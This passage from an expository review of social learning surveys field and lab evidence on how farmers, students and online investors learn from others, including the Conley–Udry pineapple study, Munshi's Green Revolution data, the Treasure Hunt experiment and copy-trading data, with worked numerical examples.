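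and without good news it is zero. If a farmer used no fertiliser last time and his contact did surprisingly well with a lot, M is positive. If the farmer used a lot and his contact did surprisingly well with none, M is negative. Dividing by experience allows for the possibility that a farmer who has grown many pineapples reacts less to one more result.

The main test estimates the equation

change in fertiliser = β₁M + β₂G + other controls,

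where G is the gap between recent fertiliser use on plots within a kilometre and the farmer's own previous use. If wet ground leads everyone nearby to use more, G should pick this up, leaving β₁ to measure learning. The other controls include wealth, clan, church and the fertiliser use of people with whom the farmer exchanged loans or gifts.

The data covered 107 pairs of successive plantings by 47 farmers. An increase of one standard deviation in M was associated with an extra 4 cedis' worth of fertiliser per plant, more than the median amount among farmers who used any. A farmer also became much more likely to change the amount he used after bad news about it, meaning that contacts who had used the same amount did worse than expected. An increase of one standard deviation in such news raised the chance that he would start or stop using fertiliser from 13 percent to about 72 percent. Bad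 news about other amounts made him less likely to change.

The timing of the response also suggests learning. Farmers hardly reacted to their contacts' successful plots when these had been planted only one survey round earlier and the results were not yet visible. They responded more to older plots. Shared weather would tend to produce the opposite pattern, because conditions are most alike for plantings close together in time.

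Conley and Udry also applied their method to maize and cassava, which the villagers had grown together for decades and had nothing left to learn about. As expected, farmers did not adjust their labour on these crops after good news from their contacts. But when the researchers replaced contacts with geographic neighbours, a one-standard-deviation increase in the index was associated with extra labour equal to a third of the average. Without data on who talked to whom, they could have mistaken this effect of shared growing conditions for learning.

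These results favour models in which people respond to how well others did over the contagion model, in which a neighbour's profit would make no difference. The farmers also resemble those in Bala and Goyal's model in two ways. Those who had grown pineapple for several years showed almost no response to good news, as expected if they had accumulated their own evidence. The villagers also thought it improper gossip to discuss a third person's farm and knew little about whom others consulted, so they could infer little from a neighbour's choice about what he had heard.

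But the study cannot distinguish Bayesian updating from simpler ways of learning. Conley and Udry note that their assumptions also fit reinforcement learning, in which people become more likely to repeat actions that have worked well. The study also doesn't show that farmers correct for the weather when they judge a neighbour's success, because the index already includes that correction.

Some of the farmers probably drew the wrong conclusion about fertiliser. About a quarter used more after good news about high levels, and their profits grew by an average of 122 cedis per plant. About as many used less after good news about low levels, and their profits grew by only 62 cedis. Some years later, the researchers found almost every pineapple grower using fertiliser, which suggests that the farmers who cut back had been misled by a few lucky harvests.

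Farmers choose whom to ask, so contacts might be alike in ways the survey missed. Conley and Udry replaced reported contacts with ones predicted from factors such as age, clan and distance, and the results for new growers held up. A harder problem is that everyone in the sample had already taken up pineapple, and people who do so may be unusually ready to learn from others. The result also may not apply everywhere. Conley and Udry cite a randomised experiment in western Kenya by Duflo, Kremer and Robinson, in which information from neighbours, or even from farmers' own experience, played very little part in decisions about fertiliser.

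### Wheat and rice in India

Farmers can learn from a neighbour's harvest only if the same crop would do about as well on their own land. Munshi (2004) tested this in *Social learning in a heterogeneous population*, using data from India's Green Revolution, when farmers were adopting new high-yielding varieties of wheat and rice. Growing conditions varied more in the rice regions, and the new rice was sensitive to farm characteristics that were hard for others to observe. Wheat growers responded strongly to their neighbours' experiences, but rice growers did not. Rice growers also appeared to experiment more on their own land.

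Sadoulet (2016), in *Review of Theories of Learning for Adopting*, sets out the model behind the test. If all farms are alike and information spreads through the whole village, the land a farmer gives to the new variety follows

A(this year) = η₀ + η₁ · A(last year) + η₂ · Ā(last year) + η₃ · ȳ(last year),

plus an error term, where A is her own acreage, Ā the village's average acreage and ȳ its average yield. Her own past acreage sums up everything the village knew a year ago. The village's acreage reveals what other farmers have since learned privately, and its yield adds the latest results. Her own yield does not appear separately, because it is just one more result from land like everyone else's.

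If farms differ in ways a farmer cannot see, she has to choose between plentiful evidence from her neighbours, which may mislead her, and scarce evidence from her own land. Suppose, ignoring the weather, that luck gives one harvest a standard deviation of 20 bushels, that she has 25 neighbours, and that the new variety yields 10 bushels more on their land than on hers. After one season, her own trial is typically off by 20 bushels as an estimate of the variety's yield on her land, while the neighbours' average is off by √(4² + 10²), or about 11. Her own average becomes more accurate every year, but the neighbours' average always includes the 10-bushel difference, so from the fourth season on she does better to rely on her own fields.

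In Ellison and Fudenberg's spatial model, people along a line also mistake a neighbour's better land for a better crop, and the mistake grows with the width of their observation window, which is fixed. The Indian rice growers seem to have narrowed their windows to little more than their own fields, which would avoid much of the error but leave each grower with less evidence. Munshi's finding thus supports the model's result that comparing unlike farms leads to mistakes, but not its assumption that people keep making the comparison.

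The contrast between the crops also helps with the problem of shared conditions. Rising prices or better seed supplies could make a whole village expand together, but they would explain Munshi's result only if they did so for wheat and not for rice. This is possible because the two crops grow largely in different regions, which may differ in other ways. The equation also allows farmers to learn from both their neighbours' choices and their neighbours' yields, so a strong response by wheat growers does not by itself favour the word-of-mouth models over models in which choices reveal private information.

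### Waiting for others to go first

Learning from neighbours can also delay adoption, because a farmer who expects them to try a new crop can learn from their results instead of running her own trial. Sadoulet describes a study by Bandiera and Rasul of 198 farmers in northern Mozambique who were deciding whether to grow sunflower. One more adopter among a farmer's family and friends was associated with a higher chance of adoption when there were few adopters, but a lower chance when there were already many.

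Mimicry or shared conditions alone would be expected to produce only a positive relationship, so the pattern suggests that some farmers were waiting for others to experiment. Neither Bala and Goyal nor Ellison and Fudenberg include this motive in their models. Sadoulet cautions, however, that the Mozambican results are only correlations.

Farmers may also wait until they have heard from more than one person. *Can Network Theory-based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (2018) reports a field experiment in Malawi that used different theories of diffusion to choose which farmers to target with a new technology. One contact is enough to persuade someone in a simple contagion, while a complex contagion requires several. By the second year, farmers with flat land, where the technology was more likely to be profitable, had adopted it more often in villages targeted using any of these theories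 than in comparison villages. In the third year, adoption was still higher in the villages targeted using the complex contagion theory.

The researchers did not find the same pattern among farmers who were less likely to hear good news about the technology. If farmers had adopted it only because of social pressure, the quality of the news should have mattered less. The experiment is therefore evidence of learning, particularly by people who want more than one report.

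Whether farmers need one report or two matters when a new crop is rare. If 1 percent of farmers grow it and each farmer asks ten others at random, almost 10 percent hear of it at least once, but only about 0.4 percent hear of it twice or more. Under the 1995 word-of-mouth rule, one lucky harvest can convert a farmer, so a rare crop spreads easily when samples are large. Farmers who need two reports would hardly ever convert unless the first growers had neighbours in common. The field evidence therefore gives some support to Bikhchandani and colleagues' objection to relying on a single report against many, and to the worry that a good new technology can fail to get started.

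### A treasure hunt among students

Researchers in Ghana had to work out which harvests gave farmers new information. Mobius, Phan and Szeidl (2015) avoided this difficulty in *Treasure Hunt* by handing out the information themselves. In May 2006, 789 students at a private American university played an online game with three questions about an imaginary treasure, such as whether Julius Caesar or Napoleon had found it. Each student received a suggested answer to every question. Each suggestion was independent of the others and had a 57.5 percent chance of being right. Students knew only that most players had the right suggestion and that it would be a good idea to talk to others.

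Anyone who got all three answers right won two cinema vouchers, however many others also won. Over four days, students could log in and change their answers as often as they liked. Each time, they were asked whom they had talked to, and they earned 25 cents for each person who also named them. Because the suggestions were random, friends with similar tastes were no more likely than strangers to start with the same one. So if one student's suggestion affected another's answer, the information must have passed between them.

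The suggestions were right 55 percent of the time, and the final answers 61.3 percent. Among the 370 students with recorded conversations, accuracy rose from 56.7 to 67 percent. These students had an average of about 26 people within two steps of them in the conversation network. The majority view among 25 independent suggestions of this quality would be right about 78 percent of the time, so much of the available information either did not reach the students or did not sway them.

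A conversation partner's suggestion influenced a student's answer about 40 percent as much as her own suggestion did. A suggestion from a partner's partner had about 11 percent as much influence, and those from anyone further away had no clear effect. With so few steps, errors had little chance to build up as they do in Jackson and colleagues' long chains. More than half of the conversations were between people who were neither friends nor friends of friends, and a map of friendships alone would have missed most of the learning.

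Mobius and colleagues also asked whether people count the same evidence twice. Suppose Carol tells Beth and Dan her suggestion, and both pass it on to Ann. In the naive model, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, Ann treats the two reports as independent evidence. In the rival model, people also pass on the source's name, so Ann knows to count the suggestion once.

The two models are hard to tell apart for news that arrives second-hand. If each intermediary passes it on with probability r, a suggestion that could reach Ann by k routes arrives at least once with probability

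1 − (1 − r)^k.

With r = 0.2, roughly the value they estimated, this is 20 percent for one route and 67 percent for five. Influence therefore rises with the number of routes even if Ann never counts anything twice. In the data, it rose from about 8 percent to about 41 percent of the weight on her own suggestion.

The test uses the people Ann talked to directly. She has already heard their suggestions, so extra routes should matter only if she double-counts. With four extra routes and r = 0.2, the naive model predicts 1.8 times as much influence as with none. The actual weights were almost the same, at 43 and 42 percent. On a scale where 0 means counting each source once and 1 means fully naive counting, the most precise estimate was 0.04.

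These students handled repeated information better than the laboratory participants who failed to allow for earlier copying. Mobius and colleagues suggest that this is because the students could explain where an answer came from, whereas participants in a typical laboratory network see only one another's guesses. The students also had few messages to keep track of, so double-counting may be more common on topics that people discuss a great deal.

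The experiment supports the assumption in Banerjee and Fudenberg's model that people can reason sensibly about a few reports, though the newcomers in the model do much harder calculations. It is also evidence against full Bayesian reasoning, because students gave a partner's suggestion less weight than their own when the two were equally reliable. They may have trusted others less, or their conversation may not have reached the answer to a particular question. The experiment cannot test whether people copy those who earn more, because nobody learned how well an answer had paid until the game was over.

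### Investors who copy traders

Krafft and colleagues studied how investors decide whom to copy, using data from more than 50,000 users of an online trading platform. Users trade currencies and other assets with real money and can copy one another's trades. They can see both how popular other traders are and how well those traders have done.

They concluded that investors treat a trader's popularity as a starting probability that this trader is the best choice, and recent performance as evidence that changes it. This is the sample-then-adopt rule that Celis and colleagues later analysed. The number of new followers a trader gains is proportional to

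current popularity × response to recent performance.

The fitted rule multiplies popularity by performance, so a trader with three times as many followers gains three times as many new ones from the same good week. If investors added the two instead, a good week would bring the same number of extra followers to an obscure trader as to a famous one. If they looked only at performance, two traders with the same recent results would gain equally, however many followers each had. If they looked only at popularity, recent results would make no difference.

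Krafft and colleagues' larger claim is the one mentioned earlier, that the group as a whole updates like a Bayesian. Suppose three traders have 60, 30 and 10 percent of the followers, and only the second has a good week. If investors who consider a trader follow with probability 0.6 after a good week and 0.4 after a bad one, the new followers divide in the ratio

0.6 × 0.4 : 0.3 × 0.6 : 0.1 × 0.4,

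or about 52, 39 and 9 percent. With the beliefs about good signals described earlier, a Bayesian who started from the old shares would reach the same figures.

They prove that the group approximates *Thompson sampling*, a successful method for one person choosing among several uncertain options. The person picks each option with a probability equal to her current estimate of the chance that it is the best, so she mostly picks options that look good but still tries the others. In the group, some investors follow the less popular traders and so test them for everyone.

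The data on individual choices, like McElreath and colleagues' crop experiment, support a rule that combines popularity with performance over the 1995 rule, which ignores popularity. They do not show why popularity matters. An investor may see popular traders more often because the site displays them prominently, or may deliberately treat a large following as a sign of skill. Both would produce the same pattern, but if display is the cause, changing the site's rankings could change whom people follow without changing what they believe.

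A model can also fit individual choices well when the group's beliefs are inaccurate. The Bayesian interpretation requires each week's results to be new evidence about lasting skill. If many traders have bet on the same currency, one favourable price movement makes them all look skilled. If good weeks are mostly luck, the group will update correctly from the mistaken assumption that they indicate skill. Popularity would then shift towards whoever had recently been lucky, as it did among Offerman and Schotter's participants.

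Bikhchandani and colleagues cite field experiments by Alevy, Haigh and List in which some financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade also followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own signals. The experimenters controlled the signals, so the participants could not all have been merely reacting to the same market news. Their mistakes were not necessarily irrational, because a Bayesian agent in a cascade would also follow a majority that happened to be wrong.
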